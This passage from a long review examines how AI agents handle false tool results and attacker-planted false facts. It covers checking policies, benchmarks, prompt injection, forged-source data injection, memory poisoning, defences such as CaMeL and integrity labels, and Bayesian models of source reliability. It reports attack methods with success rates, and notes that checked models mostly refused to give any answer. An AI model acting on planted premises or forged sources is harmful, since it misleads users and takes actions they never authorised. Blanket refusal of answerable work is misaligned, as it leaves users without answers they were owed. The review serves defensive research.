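The other part is what the agent could do after a rejection. It had to rely on memory, and on these questions Qwen scored 22.3 from memory and Llama only 2.9. The same pattern appeared within Qwen's own results. With 70% corruption, the check raised its success rate by 27 percentage points on the 73 questions Qwen could answer from memory, but made no clear difference on the other 227. Not every version of this comparison met the researchers' preset statistical threshold, so they treat it as suggestive.

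Rejecting a result helps only if the agent has something better to use. If a suspicious result is right 60% of the time and the agent's own guess is right 30% of the time, the agent should use the suspicious result, preferably with a warning.

Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning before the tool runs. They define the value of a call as

value = chance of a right final answer with the call − chance without it

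Their agent often made tool calls with no apparent value. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one, 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one, and the rest made no immediate difference. A small classifier that predicted which calls would help cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 with roughly the same accuracy. Skipping a call makes sense when the agent can see the image well enough without the tool, but skipping wouldn't help with the library catalogue, because the agent has no other way to count the books.

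### Compulsory and optional checks

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) tested whether an agent should decide for itself when to check a result. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 31 mathematics problems and a set of calculation tools. In corrupted trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. For example, a model that asked for the value of 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3 received 88/5 instead of 16.

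The researchers compared four arrangements. The first had no checking procedure. In the second, the program intercepted the model's answer and made the model review its work before resubmitting. In the other two, the model could choose to call a checker, which was a fresh copy of the model in one and a tool that tested the result by a different mathematical method in the other.

| Accuracy when a result was wrong | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
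|---|---|---|
| No checking procedure | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory review | 100% | 100% |
| Optional check by a fresh copy | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Without corruption, both models solved every graded problem, even with no checks. When the models used an optional checker, they got 25 of 26 answers right. But they called the fresh copy in only 7 of 54 corrupted trials and the other checker in 19 of 55. They often rechecked the result in some other way. When they had an optional checker but did no checking of any kind, they got only 12 of 31 trials right.

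This makes a good case for compulsory checks, but the experiment was an easy test of them because the models could do most of the sums without a tool. Each percentage in the table comes from fewer than 30 trials, and compulsory review produced a statistically significant improvement only for Haiku.

The errors were also one-off, and in 11 of the 55 trials with compulsory review, the model repeated the call and received the true value. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents on small data tables with tools that might, for instance, attach the highest revenue to the wrong shop. When the tool failed only once, a second attempt worked well even with no instruction to check. When it kept failing, agents sometimes checked the result and still adopted the wrong answer. Dip and colleagues also found that when the fault was permanent, 74.4% of answers were wrong if agents made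 every call twice, compared with 74.0% if they made each call once.

Checking can also lead an agent to reject a good result, which Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi call false distrust. With compulsory review, this happened in one of 31 uncorrupted trials (3.2%) for each model and never led to a wrong final answer. With so few trials, the true rate of false distrust could be as high as about 17%.

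A compulsory check that loses almost no right answers on easy sums can lose far more when the agent can't work out the answer itself. Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run a consistency check on every catalogue count. Wrong answers on tasks with faults fell from 70.2% to 4.5%, but right answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. The researchers suspect the models mostly refused to give a number.

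### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check depends on how often the tool fails, how much an undetected error costs, and what happens after a warning. Suppose an agent uses a calculator to total a library's book order. The figures here are invented, apart from the 3.2% rate of false distrust:

- The calculator is wrong 1% of the time, and an undetected error costs £500.
- A check costs £0.20. It catches 90% of wrong totals but also flags 3.2% of correct ones.
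- When the check flags a total, a librarian redoes the sum, which costs £5 of staff time.

The check flags 0.9% of all totals correctly and about 3.2% wrongly, or about 4.1% altogether. The table gives the average cost per order. In the last column, no librarian is available, so the agent abandons any flagged order and the library loses a £200 discount.

| | No check | Check, librarian available | Check, no librarian |
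|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | £5.00 | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| Running the check | £0.00 | £0.20 | £0.20 |
| Dealing with flagged totals | £0.00 | £0.20 | £8.14 |
| Total | £5.00 | £0.90 | £8.84 |

With a librarian, the check saves about £4.10 per order. It would stop being worthwhile if an undetected error cost less than about £45. Without a librarian, the check is just as accurate but makes things worse.

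Because the calculator is so reliable, most warnings are false. A flagged total has only a 22% chance of being wrong, so using it has an expected cost of about £111, less than the £200 lost by abandoning the order. The agent without a librarian should ignore the warning, so it has no reason to run the check.

A check with no false alarms avoids this problem. Dip and colleagues built one for catalogue counts, using the fact that every item either meets a condition or doesn't:

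count(novels in large print) + count(novels not in large print) = count(novels)

In a working catalogue, 600 + 8,400 = 9,000. If the catalogue ignores the large-print filter, all three counts are 9,000 and they no longer add up. The mismatch shows that something is wrong with the results, even though nobody knows the true count. The check assumes that records are complete and that the totals don't change between queries. It also misses errors that are consistent with one another. If the library had labelled some ordinary novels as large print, the counts would still add up.

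To prevent wrong answers reliably, the program around the agent had to act on the check. With a faulty catalogue and no protection, seven open models gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time on average. A warning that the count had failed the check lowered this only to 70.1%. When the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the average fell to 18.2%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When the program withheld the failed count and accepted only counts that had passed, the average was 1.7%.

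Almost all of that improvement came from declining to answer. The share of right answers under faults also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong count would mislead someone and the user can ask a librarian instead. The check reduced wrong answers less on six new kinds of fault, some of which it could not detect. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and the share of right answers about halved.

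### How step-level benchmarks score a wrong result

Developers use benchmarks to check whether a judge model or reward model can score an agent's steps correctly. Two recent benchmarks cover tool use, but neither is designed to test how an agent responds to a false result from a tool.

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent attempts as correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1). Misreading a tool's output gets −1, while a reasonable call that fails visibly, for example because a page is missing, usually gets 0. Judge models are instructed to score only the agent's messages, with tool messages serving "only as evidence", and to base each score on the information available at that point.

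Under these rules, an agent that repeats the catalogue's count of 9,000 would probably earn +1, because it followed the instructions, read the output correctly and had no obvious sign of a fault. Once a step earns −1, the benchmark also gives −1 to later steps that depend on it, until the agent corrects the mistake. But the benchmark never labels tool messages, so a false count could pass through several steps without triggering this rule. The outcome isn't certain, because +1 also requires a step to be factually correct, and the human annotators could consult official solutions.

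The benchmark sets a stricter standard for users' claims than for tool results. In one example, Fan and colleagues count it as an error when the agent accepts a user's claim without checking it with a tool. The benchmark has no matching rule for checking one tool against another. This omission is reasonable when tools are reliable, but the code-tool experiment suggests that models already accept tool results too readily and users' claims much less readily.

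In each of the 984 cases in *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the judge instead sees the history of a task and two possible next actions, and has to choose the correct one. In one case, the agent has to change to the right folder before copying files, and the wrong action skips this. Some histories come from reference solutions, and others from failed attempts in which a language model found the agent's first mistake.

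The errors in ToolPRMBench are all the agent's own, such as choosing the wrong tool, entering the wrong values, doing things in the wrong order or giving the user a wrong reply. The benchmark has no category for accepting a false tool result, so a judge could get a perfect score while treating every tool result as true. This gap matters because developers have a reason to select judges by their scores. Li and colleagues found that judges with higher scores were also better at choosing among an agent's attempts.

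Both benchmarks could add cases in which a tool result is false but the agent could discover this. A judge could still assess each step only on what the agent could know at the time. In the catalogue example, two more queries would have exposed the fault, so a judge could give credit to an agent that made them and withhold it from one that reported 9,000 without checking. If the agent had no way to discover the error, the step should keep its credit, since penalizing it would only teach the agent to distrust tools that work.

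## False premises planted by attackers

A false statement can reach an agent by accident, as when a broken catalogue gives it a wrong count, or because an attacker planted it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants text in an agent's reading material to change what the agent does or concludes. Much of their work concerns planted orders. An attacker can also plant a false claim that contains no order, called an injected premise here, and let the agent reason from it to the action the attacker wants.

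### An order and a false fact

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the library's reading room for a book club on Saturday, or a table at the café across the road if the room is unavailable. The café's owner wants the booking and can post on a local events page that the agent will read. The owner could post an order telling AI agents to book the café. Or the owner could post a false notice that the reading room is closed for repairs. An agent that believes the notice might reason as follows:

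- The user wants the café if the reading room is unavailable on Saturday.
- The reading room is closed on Saturday.
- So the agent should book the café.

An agent that obeys the order has no such argument. The user asked for the café only if the room was unavailable, so a judge that compares the booking with the request might notice the problem. With the false notice, there is no visible mismatch between the booking and the request. The argument is valid, its first premise is true, the page supports its second premise, and the agent is doing what the user asked, so a validity reward would give every step full credit.

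*AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a paper on agent safety, similarly separates prompt injection from misinformation. It classes an attack through outside content as prompt injection if the attack depends on embedded instructions. Misinformation covers false claims that lead an agent to choose the wrong tool or act without checking.

False claims can lead to harmful actions. *Beyond Belief* (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B-IT, a 2024 model, tools for submitting web forms, sending payments, messaging contacts and adding calendar events. Each of twenty false claims called for an action, which a user then asked the model to carry out. The model made the harmful tool call in 77 of 100 trials. It also received matching genuine requests, because a model that refuses everything would be safe but useless. It carried out 1.27 genuine requests for every harmful one. Three interventions against misinformation raised this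 ratio to between 2.07 and 3.91.

### Injected premises among other attacks

Many attacks combine an order with a false claim. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sort attacks into six classes by what each attack changes to make the model comply, in a taxonomy called PIAtlas. An attack can belong to several classes. They used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from published benchmarks and 4,000 from a contest in which people attacked an email assistant protected by live defences.

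| Class | What the attack works on | Share of benchmark attacks | Share of contest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily checks can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The supposed situation | 14% | 4% |
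| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

A false premise counts as social engineering when it gives a reason to obey, as it would if the café owner posted the order and the closure notice together. A forged tool result counts as structural spoofing. Both classes were about twice as common in the contest, where attackers faced a working defence. The classes also include other techniques, such as claims of authority, so the figures don't measure how common false premises are on their own.

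PIAtlas covers only text that carries an instruction, so it would not include the closure notice on its own. Estimates of how common attacks are have the same limit, because a scan can look for instructions aimed at AI systems, but a planted false fact looks like any other sentence on a web page. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000, and a Google study that measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

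### A hot-dog champion on the open web

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain planted a false claim in AI answers without giving the systems any orders. He published an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, in which he invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI search summaries and ChatGPT were accurately repeating his made-up result, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

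Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but Germain remained champion. He suspects that his claim had more support by then because a few blog posts and his own BBC article exposing the hoax had repeated it.

Hardly anyone else had written about competitive hot-dog eating among journalists, so the false page had little to compete with. Germain expects AI tools to do much better on common knowledge, where many sources agree. But he also found commercial examples, including an AI answer about a medical product that drew on a fake study the product's maker had put online.

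Giving an AI agent a reliable page for comparison can help it reject a false premise. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained instructions for AI agents and falsely claimed to be the official DeBank. None of the 26 models Zscaler tested accepted the fake site when they were also given the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied.

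### Orders for an answer that is almost right

Some planted instructions have nearly the same effect as a false fact. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a workshop announcement written from planning notes that list a 10 a.m. start. An attacker could try to make the model abandon the announcement and print something unrelated, or could ask for a normal announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. The paper calls the second kind of attack near-target injection because the result stays close to a legitimate answer.

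They built a benchmark, NTBench, to compare the two kinds. For each task, a language model started from an acceptable answer and proposed similar answers that were wrong or harmful, along with instructions meant to produce them. Further checks removed proposals that were acceptable. Each of seven models then faced the same three attacks of each kind per task, none adapted to a model's weaknesses. The table shows how often at least one of the three succeeded across ten sets of language tasks, excluding errors that the model also made without an attack.

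| Model | Unrelated result | Nearly right but incorrect result | Nearly right but harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

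Attackers could get subtly wrong answers from every model more easily than unrelated ones. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave an unrelated answer, but an attacker with three tries could get a subtly wrong one from it a third of the time. Meta-SecAlign-70B did no better, even though its developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection.

The pattern also appeared in two benchmarks for agents, where an attack might move a recurring payment by one day. Attacks with incorrect targets succeeded in 7.5% to 43.4% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 0% to 6.3% for attacks with unrelated targets. This comparison is less exact because attacks with incorrect targets counted as successful if the agent made a tool call with the wrong details, while attacks with unrelated targets had to achieve the attacker's goal in the simulated environment.

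The ratings seem reasonably reliable. Human experts checked a sample of the incorrect targets for language tasks and confirmed that 91.3% were wrong. They also agreed with the judge model on 91% to 93% of attack outcomes. However, all the general-purpose models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so they might resist attacks better with more reasoning.

These attacks still use orders, so a model that ignored every order in outside material would be safe from all of them. Models often fail, possibly because an order to change the time can look like a correction to the notes, which the model is supposed to use.

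### False facts with a trusted source

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that work even when a user has told an agent to believe only certain people. These attacks, called agent data injection, make the agent mistake an attacker's text for information from the system itself, such as the name of an email's sender or the record of what the agent has already done. The false premise might be that the library's manager wrote a notice, and an agent told to trust the manager will then act on that notice.

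Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable to two attacks that the researchers demonstrated. In one, a user asks the coding agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer, and the agent runs an attacker's command that it wrongly attributes to the maintainer. In the other, the agent accepts malicious code because it appears to have already reviewed a harmless version. The researchers reported the problems to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which acknowledged them.

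All three products asked the user for permission before running a command. But the reasons they displayed were based on the false premise, so a user who checked whether the command followed from those reasons would probably approve it.

Choi and colleagues first asked six models simple questions about structured data, such as who wrote the first comment. The attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on one common data format and 33.3% to 100% of the time on web-page elements. They then tested an agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, banking and other tools. Of 935 attacks that gave orders, 0.2% succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data-injection attacks.

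Both figures come from the same model in the same simulated workplaces, so they are good evidence that resistance to orders doesn't protect against false data. They don't show how often an ordinary false notice would succeed, because data injection also forges the notice's source.

### False facts that stay in memory

An agent with long-term memory may keep using a false fact planted on a web page even after the page is gone. If it saves the note "the reading room is closed on Saturdays", it could keep booking a café instead for months. Each booking would follow from the note, so a judge that saw only the later conversation would find nothing wrong with the reasoning.

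TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page that falsely presents a company as the official provider for emergency travel bookings, and saves the claim. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) includes similar tests, in which an attack corrupts a saved value and an ordinary request in a later session makes the agent use it.

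The best-known experiment, MINJA, was presented at a conference in 2025. According to TechRadar, attackers stored false records in the memories of agents running three models more than 95% of the time, and more than 70% of attacks achieved their final aim. The attackers needed no direct access to the memory. A 2026 paper on agents that use health records cautioned that these results came from idealised conditions, and that researchers know much less about realistic ones.

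Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with a record of where it came from and whether the user has confirmed it. If a new memory conflicts with an old one, the system would hold the new one until the user decides. It would also treat payment details and security contacts as riskier than other facts. The conflict check would help if the agent already had the true opening hours in memory. It wouldn't catch a false claim about something new, though a later check could still use the record of where the claim came from.

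### Training models to rank instructions

A common defence against planted instructions is to train models to rank instructions by source. Researchers at OpenAI described such an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and those in web pages and other outside material come last. A model trained this way should ignore the café owner's instruction because a web page has no authority to change the task.

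Training appears to work well against familiar orders, and Choi and colleagues credit it for GPT-5.2's 0.2% failure rate. The near-target results suggest it works less well when the order resembles the task.

Ranking gives a model no reason to reject the closure notice. The notice doesn't conflict with the user's instructions, which require the agent to find out whether the room is available. An agent that ignored statements of fact on web pages couldn't usefully search the web.

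### Filters and detectors

Other defences check the material before the model uses it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to delete planted commands and pass on the rest. Deleting every command would remove useful text, such as an email that lists the week's tasks, so they also gave the filter the user's request and trained it to keep whatever is relevant. On three benchmarks, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from over 40% to 2.2%, and it lowered performance on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks by about 1%.

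*PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, tested DataFilter on a wider range of tasks. With a small Qwen model as the main model, an average of 22% or 37% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the attack method. This rose to 58% when the attacker could revise an attack after each failure. The instructions planted in *PIArena* fitted the user's task more closely than those in many earlier tests, which may partly explain why the results differ.

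*PIArena* also tested planted falsehoods that need not contain any instruction. The next table compares these with direct instructions on Natural Questions. The last column shows how many questions the system answered correctly without an attack.

| Defence | Orders that succeeded | False facts that succeeded | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 81% | 91% |
| SecAlign++ (training) | 5% | 58% | 78% |
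| PISanitizer (filter) | 10% | 67% | 91% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 30% | 78% | 83% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 49% | 82% | 91% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 29% | 44% | 80% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 21% | 81% | 91% |
| Attention Tracker (detector) | 0% | 1% | 0% |

PISanitizer cut the success rate of orders from 49% to 10%, but that of false facts only from 81% to 67%. DataFilter barely affected the false facts, as expected from its design. A sentence like "The reading room is closed on Saturday" contains no command and is highly relevant to the user's request, so the filter should keep it.

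A detector blocks suspicious-looking material instead of editing it. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every false fact, but only because it blocked nearly everything. DataSentinel did better, rejecting planted falsehoods more often than clean text, so the falsehoods in this test probably had some recognisable feature. It still let through more than half of the falsehoods that would otherwise have succeeded.

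*PIArena* concludes that neither the models nor the defences can verify whether information is correct. It also cites OpenAI's observation that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that stopping them without the right context amounts to stopping misinformation.

### Separating planning from reading

Some defences restrict what an agent can do with untrusted text, so that nobody has to recognise an attack. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but not the retrieved text, and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the retrieved text and extracts the values the plan needs, but cannot call tools.

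For the book club, the plan might be to fetch the events page, have the second model report whether the reading room is open, and then book the room if it is and the café if it isn't. An instruction on the page to book a hotel in Paris would have no effect, because no step in the plan books hotels. But the plan does include a step that books the café, so a false notice that makes the second model report "closed" is enough to make the program book it.

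CaMeL therefore also tracks provenance by labelling each value with its source. A set of rules determines which labels are acceptable for each tool call. Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL with and without this tracking, alongside several other defences for the GPT-5.2 agent. With every defence, at most 0.7% of the attacks that gave orders succeeded, but the results for data injection were very different.

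| Defence | How it works | Data-injection attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted orders | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model compare actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before carrying it out | 40.7% |
| Randomization | Marks genuine data fields with unpredictable codes | 28.7% |
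| CaMeL, no tracking | Separates planning from reading | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal tracking | Also labels values taken from outside text | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with explicit rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | Also labels choices that depend on outside text | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 data-injection attacks, although it flagged about a third of the orders. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a person, but identified the planted data as the cause in only one case. The actions matched the user's request, which left little for AlignmentCheck to flag. A judge model that reads the same page as the agent is exposed to the same false premise.

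In the book club example, the user supplied the café's name, and the events page only determined which branch of the plan to follow. Normal tracking can miss this kind of influence, called an implicit flow, because the plan doesn't copy anything from the page into the booking. Strict tracking labels the choice of café as dependent on the page. The experiment doesn't show how much this difference contributed, because Choi and colleagues found a bug that made the normal version lose labels when the second model extracted values, so it performed worse than it should have.

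### The price of strict tracking

Strict tracking blocked every data-injection attack, but it also stopped the agent from doing much of its work. Without an attack, the agent completed 86.5% of the 96 tasks when unprotected, 36.5% with strict tracking, 81.4% with Progent and 83.3% with randomization.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. As a rough guide, suppose an attacker targets a fraction *a* of tasks, and count only the tasks completed without an attack and the attacks that succeed. Stricter protection is then worthwhile if

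harm of a successful attack / value of a completed task > (1 − *a*) × fall in task completion / (*a* × fall in attack success)

If attackers target 1% of tasks, adding Progent is worthwhile when a successful attack does more than about 19 times as much harm as a completed task does good. Switching from Progent to strict CaMeL is worthwhile when that ratio exceeds about 200. A developer might reasonably make that switch for bank transfers, but it would be hard to justify for café bookings.

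Strict tracking makes agents much less useful because they often need outside information to decide what to do. If the user asks an agent to pay an emailed bill, the amount and the recipient come from the email. The system can't tell from the label whether the bill is genuine, so it has to block the payment or ask the user. Wang and colleagues similarly say that system-level defences perform poorly on tasks where data is meant to influence the agent's next step.

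### Letting information inform but not authorise

The idea behind these labels comes from computer security in the 1970s, when Kenneth Biba proposed a model for protecting the integrity of data by preventing unauthorized changes. The strictest form of the model bars a program from reading data of lower integrity than its own or writing to data of higher integrity.

A search agent can't follow the first of these rules, because reading unverified pages is its job. A gentler version of Biba's model allows the reading but lowers the reader's integrity to match. Information-flow control, which tracks labels as data moves through a system, applies the same principle to individual values:

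integrity of a result = lowest integrity of anything it depends on

FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues described in 2025, labels an agent's data for integrity as well as secrecy. It checks those labels against fixed rules before the agent acts.

This leads to a practical rule that an agent may use low-integrity information when answering, but may not take a consequential action based on that information alone. Gong and colleagues take a similar view of instructions in outside material, which an agent may use to guide its work but not as permission to depart from the user's task. The integrity rule is broader because it also covers facts.

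In the book-club task, the user's request has high integrity and the events page has low integrity. The choice of the café depends on both, so its integrity is low. The agent may report that the page lists the reading room as closed. But if a booking requires a deposit, the agent needs more than the page before it pays. It could check the library's booking system, which the developer has marked as trusted, and act on the result. It could also show the user the notice and ask whether to go ahead. Or the user could decide in advance to rely on the events page and accept the risk of a false notice.

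If the labels and rules are correct and complete, an attacker who controls only low-integrity text can't cause a protected action without approval from a trusted source. This holds whether the text contains instructions or false claims, and it doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack.

The guarantee depends on the labels, and the bug in CaMeL's normal version shows how easily they can be lost when one model summarises or extracts text for another. They can also be lost in an agent's memory. If the agent saves the closure notice without its label, it may later treat the notice as its own knowledge. Developers also have to decide which actions count as consequential, and Choi and colleagues note that writing complete rules is difficult when an agent has many tools. User approval is another weak point, because a person who sees only the agent's valid reasoning has no more reason to object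 than a judge does.

An integrity label records who could have written or changed a piece of information, not whether it is true. The library's own website may deserve a high-integrity label and still list last year's hours, and an anonymous post on the events page may be right. The rule blocks so much legitimate work because it treats true and false notices from the same page identically.

The rule also can't make an answer true. If the user only asks whether the reading room is open on Saturday, the agent takes no consequential action by answering. It reads the false notice and replies that the room is closed, and the user books the café in person. The answer is false even if the system has carefully tracked where it came from. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's rules to stop unsafe data from reaching the final answer, but a research agent could report very little if it had to leave out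 everything from unverified pages. The system can instead show the label with the answer, so that the user knows the claim came from an events page anyone can edit.

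## How much weight a source deserves

Labels can stop an agent from acting on a page that anyone can edit, but the agent still has to decide how much to believe the page. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the agent knows how reliable its sources are and whether they copied from one another. On the web, the agent rarely knows either, so researchers have built systems that estimate reliability while the agent runs.

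### A partly reliable witness

Suppose an agent is checking whether a library opens on Sundays. Few libraries nearby do, so the agent starts with a probability of 0.2. It then finds a page that lists Sunday hours.

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, gives a simple model of an unreliable source. They developed it for scientific instruments and applied it to witnesses in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. With probability *r*, the source is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise, it makes the claim with probability *a*, whether or not it is true.

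If the library does open on Sundays, the page will list Sunday hours with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If it doesn't, only an unreliable page will list them, which has probability (1 − *r*)*a*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / ((1 − *r*)*a*)

The agent multiplies its odds by this ratio. With *r* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Odds of 1 to 4 become even, and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The table shows the result for other evidence.

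| Evidence that the library opens on Sundays | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| One page | 0.50 |
| Two independent pages | 0.80 |
| One page and a copy of it | 0.50 |
| One page whose author checks again and repeats the claim | 0.64 |
| One page, if unreliable pages always make the claim (*a* = 1) | 0.38 |

The copy adds nothing because it would list Sunday hours whether or not the library opened. A second check by the same author helps a little. In this model, an unreliable source answers at random each time, so a consistent answer suggests that the source is reliable. Leaving the same text on a website for another month does not count as a second check. The last row would fit a directory that, without real information, lists every library as open daily.

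An unlikely claim should also make the agent trust its source less (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020, *Formal models of source reliability*). After the first page lists Sunday hours, the probability that the page is reliable falls from 0.6 to 0.375. That probability returns to 0.6 if a second, independent page agrees.

An odd claim can be more credible than an ordinary one. Suppose an unreliable page picks a closing time at random from 100 possibilities, and two independent pages both give 4:10. The initial probability of 4:10 is only 0.01, but the pages are so unlikely to agree on it by chance that their agreement raises the probability to 0.996. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. It fails badly if the pages share a text, because copying reproduces odd details exactly.

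### How the web breaks the model

The model needs sources whose errors are independent. François Claveau, a philosopher of science, summarizes Bovens and Hartmann's idea of varied evidence as evidence whose sources don't share potential reasons for being unreliable. His example is two experiments on faster-than-light neutrinos that were only partly independent. Likewise, two pages listing a library's hours can have different authors but copy the hours from the same directory.

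If the model gives the second page a 50% chance of being a copy, the page's agreement raises the probability from 0.5 to only 0.6, instead of the 0.8 an independent page would give. An agent that can't tell whether a page is a copy should therefore give it much less weight than a page it knows is independent.

The model also assumes the agent finds each source by chance, but a search engine chooses pages that match the query. Suppose ten unreliable pages discuss the library, and each has an independent 50% chance of listing Sunday hours. The chance that at least one does is 99.9%, and a search for "library open Sunday" will probably put that page near the top. Finding it is then weak evidence that the library opens on Sunday, much as if *a* were close to 1. Publishers can also exploit the ranking through generative engine optimization, which means writing pages so that AI search systems find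 them easily. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can lift false pages above true ones.

Another assumption, that an unreliable source makes claims at random, fails when the source is an attacker. A liar chooses claims because they are false, so a report from a known liar should make the agent believe the claim less. But the agent usually won't know that a source is lying, and an attacker who imitates a trusted site gains that site's influence. If the agent gives the library's own website an *r* of 0.95, one page there, or on a convincing fake, raises the probability of Sunday opening from 0.2 to 0.91.

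One value of *r* per source is too crude. The library's website is probably an excellent source for its opening hours but a poor one for whether its café is the best in town. It may also be reliable about regular hours but slow to post holiday closures.

### Belief by default or only with support

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much to trust testimony (what other people tell us) from an unfamiliar source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, whose view goes back to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is some reason for doubt.

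Reductionists object that believing by default is gullible, since it would allow someone to believe an anonymous blogger just because nothing counted against the post. Their opponents reply that the stricter rule excludes too much. A traveller seems entitled to believe a stranger's directions to a hotel, and a small child to believe a parent, though neither has checked the speaker's record. Some philosophers take a middle position, in which the hearer needs an independent reason for trust, but not a strong one if the speaker is in fact reliable.

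Before relying on a page, a reductionist would want an agent to have a record of the site's past accuracy or to test the claim with its own tools. An agent can easily recalculate a sum, but opening hours are hard to check because a search agent mostly has only other pages to compare them with. A non-reductionist would let the agent believe the page until it found a conflict. Some versions of this view also require the hearer to watch for signs of error, so the agent would at least have to notice an old date or a contradictory source.

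Belief by default seems hard to defend for agents on the open web. Reid's case for it rests partly on people's natural tendency to tell the truth and to sense when others aren't. Attackers don't share the tendency to tell the truth, and agents have often repeated false claims from web pages even after finding evidence against them. But an agent that demanded full independent support would be unable to answer most questions. The middle position is more workable if the amount of support required depends on how much harm an error would do.

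### The preferences models already have

Language models favour some sources over others even without being given reliability scores. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The people, places and organisations were fictional, so the models couldn't rely on memory. The researchers measured how each model's preference changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources.

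All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven favoured both governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly in *DRNoise*, where a forum post misled it less than a trade review. These preferences are sensible starting points, but repeating information from a less credible source could reverse the preference for more credible ones. A model that switches for this reason is mistakenly treating a copy as independent evidence.

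Developers also can't rely on asking a model which sources it trusts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly favoured one kind of source when asked directly but the opposite kind when it had to resolve a conflict.

### Where a reliability score comes from

An agent could try to learn *r* from the reports, trusting a source more when it agrees with what the agent already believes. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that did this over ten reports from one source. When the agents started with no useful information about the claim, they were hardly more accurate than agents whose trust stayed fixed at about two-thirds. They also failed to recognise a consistent liar, because they began with mild trust and accepted the first lies, which later lies seemed to confirm. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two leading models solves the problem when there is no record of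 a source's past accuracy.

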